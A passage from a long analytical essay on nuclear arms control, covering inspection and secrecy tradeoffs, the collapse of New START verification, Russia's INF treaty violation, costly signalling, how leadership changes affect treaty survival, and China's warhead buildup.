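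But inspectors also improve A's prospects in a conflict. With these numbers, once A's 5.5 rises above about 5.62, no division of the 10 satisfies both sides. Either A would rather use what it has learned, or B would rather throw the inspectors out and arm. If each extra ten points of detection adds 0.02 to A's prospects, a deal is possible at any detection rate from about 73% upward. The minimum rises from 69% because A can now ask for a little more. If each ten points adds 0.05, A's prospects reach 5.62 when it catches only 64% of attempts. B then needs closer watching than it can safely allow, so there is no deal, although both sides would gain from one.

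The inspecting state, A, also has a commitment problem because it can't credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors find. If inspections revealed only whether the other state was complying, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that much the same holds when both states can arm and inspect.

How much inspection conflicts with military secrecy depends on the weapon and the country. Factories that make the explosive material for warheads are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Turning that material into bombs is small-scale work that a base could pass off as ordinary explosives testing. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less when everyone has a hundred. That favors Trump's cap over "denuclearization"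 in the usual sense. A government that conceals a lot, as China's does, has more to lose from any inspection.

### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman first test the argument on Iraq. To be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and question the security office that had concealed the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have opened these sites without endangering Saddam. This conclusion is too strong, because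 overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and even perfect inspections might not have satisfied Washington.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on battleships but none on armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. Its admirals feared that inspectors would discover how far their stocks of war material had fallen.

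Dodge reports that Germany declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons but built it at 41,700. The British Admiralty rejected its own intelligence service's estimates and grasped the full size of the error only seventeen months after the ship sank. Coe and Vaynman concede that spies missed small excesses in tonnage, but in this case the spies were more accurate than the officials who read their reports.

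During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar deal succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count launchers. Intermediate-range missiles traveled on trucks, so verifying a ban on them required inspectors. Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," but backed down when it realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American plants. The negotiators settled on much narrower inspection rights, including a sensor at a factory gate that showed only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

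Coe and Vaynman use military spending to show that arms control is rare, and don't count how many agreements governments attempted or how many failed. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, most of it not limited by any agreement. The three arms races they study make up a large share of past spending, so the cases are important, but that share doesn't establish how often fear of inspectors stopped a deal. Objecting to inspectors is also a convenient excuse for a government that wants to keep building weapons.

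### How New START was checked

New START shows how much checking two hostile governments can accept. According to the U.S. State Department, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On those visits, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

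Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles and the Americans had picked at random, they would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one in a year. The chance rises to 65% if 10% of missiles are overloaded, and to 89% if 20% are. So small-scale cheating could go unnoticed for a while, but large-scale cheating probably couldn't. American governments have accepted this risk. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that they called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

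Inspections also tested a stream of other information. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side told the other when one moved or changed status. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The system came apart in stages:

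| Measure | What it revealed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Warheads on a chosen missile | Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of COVID-19; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Joint commission | Each side's answers to complaints | Russia called off the November 2022 meeting and agreed to no other |
| Twice-yearly data | Total missiles, bombers and warheads, and warheads at each missile base | Russia's last figures were for September 2022; the United States withheld its own from March 2023 |
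| Notifications | Missiles entering or leaving service | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States that June |

Russia argued that American sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from traveling. It later argued that the United States was in material breach of the treaty and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The United States replied that Russian inspectors were free to come and that the suspension had no legal force. It called its own withholding of data a reversible countermeasure meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

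Putin and his foreign ministry also said that inspections could help Ukraine attack Russian bases, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, and it isn't absurd during a war, but it probably wasn't the main reason. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin demanded, as conditions for resuming, that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks. Neither would have made inspections safer.

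Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, so the loss mainly affected the count of warheads. Russia last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. A single submarine returning from long maintenance with its missiles loaded could have pushed it over, and Washington no longer received notice of such changes. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during 2024. It adds that full inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, and that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security.

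### The missile that broke the intermediate-range treaty

The 1987 treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometers. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the State Department publicly declared that Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile. According to Dodge, the United States took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes, and repeated the charge every year until 2018 while Russia expanded the program. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

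The argument was over how far the missile, which Russia calls the 9M729, could fly. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first tested it from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometers, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. By his account, each set of tests looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

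Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officers a launcher and a missile container. American officials stayed away because inspecting a parked launcher wouldn't reveal the missile's range. Russia also complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but weeks after leaving the treaty it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

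Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, since Washington kept its raw intelligence secret to protect its sources. During Trump's first term, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an annual report on treaty violations for offering little evidence for its charges. But the NATO allies endorsed the finding on the missile in December 2018. Later evidence also favors the American account. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers.

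American intelligence therefore detected the cheating without inspectors and early enough to respond, but the United States had no way to prove the charge in public or make Russia stop.

### Whether Washington looks away

Dodge thinks the problem is in Washington. To respond to a violation, a government that has celebrated a treaty would have to admit that the treaty failed, ask for more military spending and tell voters that they are less safe than before. It therefore waits until the evidence is undeniable, and the violator learns that it can cheat with little consequence. She quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who warned decades ago that "detecting violations is not enough", because whether the violator gains depends on what happens afterward. Her best case is interwar Germany, where for several years the victors of 1918 could inspect almost anywhere, but did little about the violations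 they found.

Dodge makes the same charge about New START. When the Senate was considering the treaty, the State Department told it that a Russian leader tempted to cheat would have to consider America's ability to load many extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers. After Russia stopped the inspections, Washington did not add those warheads. Dodge wants a "red team" of designated critics to advise every negotiation, and Congress to require each administration to state the consequences of cheating in advance.

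Some supporters of arms control reply that violations have causes worth examining. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, accepts that Russia cheated on the intermediate-range treaty but suggests that it may have come to think the military balance had tilted against it. In such cases, adjusting the terms may save a treaty when accusations won't. He adds that while Russia has tended to cheat, the United States has tended to withdraw, even from agreements that the other side was keeping. The Soviet Union also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 missile-defense treaty, and admitted it in 1989, four years after Reagan's government made the charge. Perkovich treats this as a violation that Moscow corrected, while Dodge credits political change inside the Soviet Union and hardly credits American pressure.

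Dodge is right that Washington responded slowly to the missile, and she explains the delay convincingly. Her case against treaties is weaker because she lists violations without weighing them against the limits that held. Under New START, after more than four years without inspections, the worst breach of the numerical limits that the United States alleged was a small excess. Loading more American warheads in response would have been strange, because it would have ended the limits to punish a breach of the inspections. Without a treaty, Russia might still have built its cruise missile, and Washington would have had less reason to object.

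Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, draws a different lesson from the same record. He blames Moscow and Beijing for most of the damage, but proposes a new treaty with Russia built around inspections and information, with no emphasis on numerical limits. This would deal directly with doubts about conduct, but it would require Russia to restore the inspections and information it withdrew in 2023.

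### Signals that cost something

Inspections show what a rival is doing. A state can show its intentions by making a gesture that a state with worse intentions would not make. Political scientists call this a costly signal, and Andrew Kydd has modeled how such signals build trust between rivals.

The earlier payoffs show how it works. Suppose each of two rivals may be either cautious, with stag-hunt payoffs, or grasping, with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is cautious. That is below the 50% that restraint needs, so if they had to settle everything at once, both would build. Now let them disarm in two steps, and let each take the other's restraint in the first step as proof of caution. The size of the first step decides whether that belief is justified:

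| Share of the stakes in the first step | Cautious state: restrain or build | Grasping state: restrain or build |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.46 or 1.06 | 1.70 or 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.25 or 1.15 | 1.40 or 1.45 |
| 80% | 1.04 or 1.24 | 1.10 or 1.72 |

If the first step is small, a grasping state will take it in order to cheat on the larger step that follows, so its restraint is no evidence that it is cautious. If the first step is very large, even a cautious state won't risk it. At sizes in between, only a cautious state takes the step, so each side learns which kind of state the other is. With these payoffs, a well-sized first step can work even when trust is as low as about 17%.

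Gorbachev's early gestures were like the 20% row. When he suspended nuclear tests in 1985, American officials dismissed it as propaganda, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Kydd argues that later moves persuaded the West because they required bigger sacrifices. In the 1987 treaty Gorbachev gave up many more missiles than Reagan did and let inspectors in, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops. Leaders have an advantage here, because negotiators don't have the authority to offer cuts that large.

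By this standard, China's advance notice of its missile tests in 2024 and 2026 was a weak signal, because China could have given it just as easily if it wanted to dominate. Its practice of keeping most warheads apart from their missiles is a stronger signal because it would slow a surprise attack, though outsiders can't easily confirm it. Xi could go further by publishing the number of China's warheads or by stopping work on silos that American satellites can see. Putin could let inspectors back in. Trump's offers have mostly been words, and he said the one cut he described at Shenzhen was something China had requested and he found hard to grant.

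Costly signals are weak evidence of what will happen later. Gorbachev showed convincingly what he wanted in 1987, but he could not commit the people who would govern Russia after him, and they built the missile that violated the INF Treaty he had signed that year.

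## Whether a deal outlasts the leaders who made it

A leader's successor can end a deal without cheating, either by giving notice and leaving or by letting it expire. How long a deal stays in force is therefore a separate question from whether the parties comply with it. Russia violated the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles for years while the treaty stayed in force. Iran was keeping to the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal, according to UN inspectors, when the United States withdrew. Inspections can't protect a deal from a successor who wants to end it, because inspectors can't find out what a future leader will want.

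### Four American exits

Since 2001, US presidents have taken the country out of four important arms agreements:

| Agreement | Made by | Left by | Time in force | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon | George W. Bush, June 2002 | Nearly 30 years | It stopped the United States building defenses against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states" |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama | Trump, May 2018 | Under 3 years | Its limits ended too soon and did not cover ballistic missiles |
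| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Reagan | Trump, August 2019 | 31 years | Russia had broken it, and China was free to build the same missiles |
| Open Skies, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other | George H. W. Bush | Trump, November 2020 | Nearly 19 years | Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia |

Republican presidents made three of these agreements and later Republican presidents left them, so party loyalty did not protect them. But George W. Bush and Trump had each succeeded a Democrat. The two oldest treaties had also survived several changes of president, and five of Nixon's successors kept the missile-defense treaty before the sixth, Bush, left it.

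When one side leaves a deal, the other may take years to respond fully. In 2001, when George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Moscow renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons meant to get past American defenses and blamed the American exit for them. bne IntelliNews' *Trump shoots down Putin's offer to restart missile control deal talks* dates the dismantling of the Cold War security system from Bush's withdrawal.

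The Iran deal was the easiest to leave because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so three years later. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%.

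American law gives ratified treaties only limited protection against withdrawal. The Constitution sets out how to approve a treaty but not how to leave one. When Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end treaties. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration gave notice without it. A treaty mostly adds a waiting period, six months for the three in the table, and political consequences for leaving.

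Rejoining a deal is harder than leaving it. Joe Biden wanted to restore the Iran nuclear deal, but the United States and Iran could not agree on how. He also decided against rejoining the Open Skies Treaty, which Russia left in December 2021.

### The end of New START

New START was due to expire on February 5, 2021, and allowed one extension of up to five years. Trump's first administration spent 2020 seeking a broader deal. After taking office on January 20, Biden accepted the full five years, and the United States and Russia completed the extension two days before the deadline, without a Senate vote. The change of president saved the treaty, but it could not be extended again and expired in February 2026.

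The New START limits survived the end of inspections and Putin's suspension of the treaty in 2023. On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports that he also warned against steps that would upset the balance of deterrence, citing American preparations to put missile interceptors in space. After that year, Russia would decide whether to keep the limits longer. Vorontsov (2025), a Russian diplomat, told a UN committee in October that the period would be "at least" a year.

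Putin gave up little by making the offer. According to RUSI's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, he was proposing to keep limits that both countries were already observing. He did not offer to bring back inspections. But Washington would also have given up little by accepting, unless it wanted to deploy more warheads within the year.

Trump called Moscow's proposal to keep observing New START's limits a "good idea", but by February 4, the day before the treaty expired, Moscow had still not received a formal answer. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a last attempt to save the limits, in which American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing them informally for six months while they negotiated. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On February 5, hours after the treaty expired,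 Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said Russia was "grossly" violating it (DW, 2026). His accusation against Russia was fair about inspections but not about the treaty's numerical limits.

Some later accounts treat the six-month understanding as agreed. But the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said on February 17, "I know of no such agreement", and that the matter was still in the president's hands.

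Russia says it has kept to the limits since then. Sergei Lavrov, its foreign minister, told parliament on February 11 that it would do so only as long as the United States did. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that this was still the policy. It quoted a foreign ministry source who said that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders can't confirm Russia's warhead count.

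There is no public sign that the United States has exceeded the old limits either, but it is preparing the means to do so. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference the day after the treaty expired that the president could draw on undeployed warheads and launchers. Congress had already voted $62 million to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines, but barred the Pentagon from spending it before March 2026. Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție* reported that the administration announced a review of its nuclear program that month, with a larger and more varied arsenal among the main options. In September, the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also wanted more short-range weapons.

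New weapons will take years. Sentinel, the next American intercontinental missile, was at least 81% over budget in 2024, and its first flight has slipped by about four years. Either country could expand its arsenal fastest by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the American negotiator of New START, told a Senate committee in February that Russia could do this faster than the United States. Ten months after the treaty expired, the two countries are roughly where Putin's offer would have put them, but only Russia has promised anything.

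### What usually happens when leaders change

Four American exits do not prove that new leaders generally drop their predecessors' promises. The best evidence comes from military alliances. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) reports that when a new leader relied on different domestic supporters from the last one, as when one party replaces another, autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early, but the change made little difference in democracies. This contradicts the common worry that democracies are unreliable because they replace their leaders so often.

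*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found that democracies were also steadier in their UN votes and sanctions, though not in trade. Leeds and Mattes argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course. Their trade result conflicts with *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004), which found that a change of leader cut trade in autocracies and barely affected it in democracies.

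These findings apply only loosely to arms control. Allies' armies and ministries grow used to working together, but arms limits are agreed between rivals, and few voters would miss them. That may be why the United States has kept its main alliances while leaving arms agreements.

Still, the research is a reason to worry about leadership changes in Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington. Putin is 74 and Xi is 73, and neither has named a successor. Trump's term ends on a known date, but nobody knows when Russia or China will change leaders. A new leader there with different backers might have more freedom to drop a deal.

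### Whether a treaty lasts longer

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements that the United States reported between 1982 and 2012. Only 5% were treaties, and the rest were executive agreements. A typical executive agreement had about a 40% chance of ending by the close of the period, compared with 14% for a treaty. (Nyarko also gives 50% and 15%, but those are cumulative hazards, which are higher than probabilities.) The gap remained after he controlled for the subject, the partner country and the president.

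Nyarko thinks treaties outlast executive agreements because winning Senate approval takes political effort, so a president who seeks it must be serious about the deal. If so, treaties should have the biggest advantage when the president has little support in the Senate. His estimates imply that a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 73% lower than an executive agreement's when support was weak and 69% lower when it was stronger. The difference is small, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

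Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignores how long each agreement was meant to last. For example, the United States made four successive food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. Each one ended, but the cooperation continued. Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term, which could explain much of the gap in how long the two lasted.

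A fixed term can also persuade a state to sign something it would reject as permanent. When coffee exporters negotiated quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They settled because the agreement would expire and they could bargain again. China is in the African producers' position. It would hardly accept a permanent ceiling far below the American and Russian arsenals, but it might accept one for five years.

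The weakness of a fixed-term deal is that someone has to negotiate its replacement. The coffee producers Koremenos studied did so three times, in 1968, 1976 and 1983. The United States and Russia had five extra years to replace New START but never began serious negotiations.

### Upheaval as an opening

Changes of leader can also make a deal possible. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds that a rivalry is much more likely to end after one side's leader comes to depend on different supporters. *A certain gamble* (2023) disputes this, arguing that a new leader may be conciliatory but that only a change in a rival's governing institutions can be expected to end the rivalry.

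In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman makes the fullest argument that upheaval helps arms control. She studies domestic political volatility, her term for changes, such as a new leader or mass protests, that make a shift in foreign policy possible. Volatility makes other governments less sure of what they believed about a country, and she argues that this can lead them to a deal in two ways.

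On the hedging path, two states trust each other enough to restrain themselves without a written deal. Upheaval in one makes the other less confident, so they write the deal down and add light monitoring, such as reports on their own forces. On the risking path, the states have no deal because each expects the other to cheat. Upheaval in one raises the possibility that it has changed, which makes a deal worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections.

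The earlier arithmetic on how far checking can replace trust shows why the two paths need different monitoring. A country that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at p must be able to catch at least 1/(1 + 2p) of any cheating:

| Chance that the rival restrains | Share of cheating a country must catch |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 83% |

Suppose satellites alone catch 40% of cheating. At 90% trust, the two countries need nothing more. If an upheaval cuts trust to 60%, exchanging data may make up for the lost trust. At 30%, good inspections might be enough. At 10%, the countries would need more inspection than either would probably allow. Vaynman's model is more elaborate but follows the same logic.

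Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Her 2014 dissertation, which grew into the book, tested the argument on agreements between 1816 and 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes. The type of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations.

Her main case is the 1987 missile treaty, an example of risking. Gorbachev's rise made American officials less certain that Moscow would cheat, and in September 1987 they were still arguing in front of Reagan about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere. Soviet advisers had doubts too. In December 1986 they noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" after his party's midterm losses and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. She also examines the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore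 Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the Iran nuclear deal.

Trump's party has also just lost the midterms, so Vaynman's argument offers some hope. But in 1987 the main uncertainty was about Gorbachev, a new leader who was replacing his predecessors' officials. Putin and Xi have governed for many years and have given Washington little reason to change its mind about them.

Vaynman explains why states sign agreements, and her cases show that an agreement prompted by upheaval may not last. India and Pakistan were fighting in Kashmir within three months of the Lahore agreement. The next American president withdrew from the Iran deal. The missile treaty lasted 31 years, but Russia was violating it well before it ended. Only the peace between Egypt and Israel is still in force, even though Sadat, who signed it, was assassinated and his successor was overthrown. The United States has given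 both countries large amounts of aid since, so each new Egyptian leader has had a reason to keep the peace.

### Quick deals and slow ones

Leaders can make a personal deal in days, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, but their successors can drop it just as fast. A ratified treaty takes longer and usually requires concessions at home, but the other side gets notice before a withdrawal, and leaving is more embarrassing.

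Neither a treaty nor an informal deal is certain to outlast the leaders who made it. Reagan campaigned against Carter's unratified SALT II treaty, yet he kept to its main limits until 1986 because abandoning them would have freed the Soviet Union to build more. The 1991 withdrawals have mostly held for 35 years, although the United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, a type of weapon Bush removed from them. Successors keep informal deals while it suits them, and a treaty probably helps most when they doubt that a deal still benefits them.

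A leader could use a quick deal to buy time to negotiate a treaty. Trump could have accepted Putin's offer of a year of restraint and had officials spend that year working on one. He has about 25 months left in office. New START took 22 months from the decision to negotiate until it entered into force, and its negotiators had only two countries to satisfy and 15 years of inspections under START I to draw on. Negotiators of a treaty that included China would have to satisfy a third country with no such inspection history, so Trump's successor would probably have to finish the work.

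## The countries and weapons a Washington-Moscow deal leaves out

In 1987 the American and Soviet leaders controlled nearly every nuclear weapon in the world. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1984 American intelligence study estimated that China had 150 to 360 warheads. Even 360 would have been about 0.5 percent of the world's total, so China could do little to upset what Reagan and Gorbachev agreed.

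Other countries still had some influence. The Reykjavik formula would have let Moscow keep 100 intermediate-range warheads in Asia, but Japan objected, and Gorbachev gave them up in July 1987. The next month, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap 72 older West German missiles that carried American warheads, because Moscow had made the missiles an obstacle to signing.

The United States and Russia still have about 86% of the world's warheads. But China now has enough warheads to affect American planning, and Russia wants to bargain over weapons and disputes that a limit on warheads would not cover.

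### How fast China is building

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its count of China's stockpile rose by about 100 a year, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. According to Korda's *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026), the latest edition of the Pentagon's annual report describes slower production through 2024 but keeps the forecast. The Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035. To get from SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 warheads a year, nearly four times as many as it added in 2025.

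Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how the Pentagon can report both a slowdown and a "massive nuclear expansion". China's missile and silo numbers may be growing faster than its warhead count. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's warhead count only by assuming that China has already made up to 160 warheads for those silos.

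They also think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 into the future. Earlier forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. The 1984 study forecast that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and a 1999 study forecast over 460 by 2020, more than twice the real number. Then in 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, but by its own count that took about two years.

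China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, so a stockpile of that size by 2030 is plausible. A much larger force would need new production, possibly from two reactors at Xiapu, on the southeast coast. Russia supplied the first fuel for the reactors, which China says are for civilian use. Forecasts for the 2030s are mostly guesses about those reactors.

### What Washington and Beijing want

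Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, says China's growth has made two-way arms control obsolete. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, Rubio (2026) warns that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". "Peer" overstates China's position, since even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the usable American stockpile.

Washington complains that New START left out too many of Russia's weapons. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) points to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. The head of US Strategic Command estimates that Russia has about 4,600 usable warheads, of which 2,600 are for long-range forces, so roughly 2,000 fell outside the treaty. DiNanno said Russia had expanded its short-range force, but Kristensen and Korda point out that his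 own department reported a month later that it saw no sign of a large-scale increase in those warheads.

China gave its fullest answer on joining disarmament talks in its April report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) rejects three-way talks with the United States and Russia "at this stage" as not "fair, reasonable, or realistic". It says those two countries, as the largest nuclear powers, must first make substantial cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. All the nuclear powers should then join "when conditions are ripe". Beijing has not said how large the cuts must be or where its own buildup will stop, so nobody can tell when its condition would be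 met.

In February, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning also accused the United States of using a supposed Chinese threat as a pretext for military deployments in Asia, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). In October, after Trump said talks were under way, she repeated that China's forces were on a different scale, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*.

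In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of China as one of three equals. He told Trump and Putin that major powers have distinct responsibilities and that getting on well was mandatory, according to The Standard's *Positive major-power ties a 'mandatory' task, Xi tells Putin and Trump* (2026). But his government says the United States and Russia bear the "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament. Global Times' *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen* (2026) reported that Xi also asked each country to respect the others' core interests and not challenge their red lines. Beijing counts Taiwan among its core interests and had already broken off nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to the island.

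### Three stockpiles and three formulas

China's complaint about fairness is easiest to judge with numbers. These are SIPRI's totals for January 2026 under the formulas that leaders might propose:

| | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's totals | 5,420 | 5,042 | 620 |
| Halve everything | 2,710 | 2,521 | 310 |
| Equal ceiling of 3,000 | 3,000 (down 45%) | 3,000 (down 40%) | up to 3,000 (nearly five times as many) |
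| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 (down 82%) | 1,000 (down 80%) | up to 1,000 (61% more) |

Beijing would object to a freeze because it would make China's eight-to-one disadvantage permanent just as China was narrowing the gap. Washington would also object, because a freeze would preserve Russia's lead in short-range weapons.

Halving the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals would reduce China's usable warheads by the largest share. If the United States and Russia scrapped their retired warheads first, the United States would lose about 32% of its usable warheads and Russia 38%. China has no retired warheads, so it would lose 50%. On his way home from Shenzhen, Trump called the difficulty of halving psychological, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

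Equal ceilings would satisfy China's wish for equality, but Russia has a particular reason to refuse them. As Reuters' *Why is Putin talking about new nuclear weapons treaty with US?* (2025) explains, Russia's nuclear arsenal lets Putin meet an American president as an equal, which its economy and conventional army would not. Equal ceilings would also leave the United States facing two rivals that together had twice as many nuclear weapons as it did.

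No set of warhead numbers can resolve that last worry if all three countries share it. If each insists on having at least as many warheads as its two rivals combined, then their combined total must be at least twice itself, which is possible only at zero. They can avoid this problem by giving up on matching. A country that can still retaliate after being attacked does not need as many warheads as its rivals, but it does need to believe that enough of its own would survive and reach their targets.

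### Linkage and strategic stability

Linkage means refusing to settle one issue until another is settled too. Russia has the longest list of linked issues. At various times it has wanted to include missile defense, British and French nuclear forces, long-range conventional missiles, new military technologies and American support for Ukraine.

Most of these demands come under the heading of strategic stability. Washington and Moscow defined this narrowly in 1990 as a situation in which neither side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Russia now uses the phrase for nearly everything that affects the military balance. Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov said the day after Shenzhen that it would be rash to reduce stability to the nuclear factor alone when new military technologies keep appearing, according to Interfax. For China, strategic stability means ending plans for first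 use of nuclear weapons and stopping work on global missile defenses. The three leaders committed themselves to strategic stability in Shenzhen without saying which definition they meant.

Missile defense is the best-founded of these concerns, and it matters most to the country with the fewest warheads. If a first strike destroyed 80% of a country's usable warheads and interceptors then stopped 50 of those it fired back, Russia, with 4,400, would have 880 left and land 830. China would have 124 left and land 74. If China had first agreed to halve its stock, it would have 62 left and land 12. The 80% and the 50 are invented, and present interceptors are far less effective than that. But SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, so Beijing has reason to plan for better ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of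 the Final Document* (2026) calls the connection between offensive and defensive forces "inseparable". The United States has so far offered no limit on defenses.

Russia cares about conventional missiles for similar reasons, since accurate ones might destroy silos or command posts without a nuclear explosion. In 2025 Washington was planning to put Tomahawk and other missiles in Germany. Britain and France together have about 500 usable warheads, and Moscow assumes both countries would side with the United States in a war.

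Putin has used the link between arms control and Ukraine mostly as leverage, both by withholding cooperation and by offering it. In 2023 he cited the war to withhold inspections. In 2025, before the Anchorage meeting, he raised the prospect of a nuclear deal. Reuters suggested that progress on arms control could help him persuade Trump to hold off on new sanctions while the war went on.

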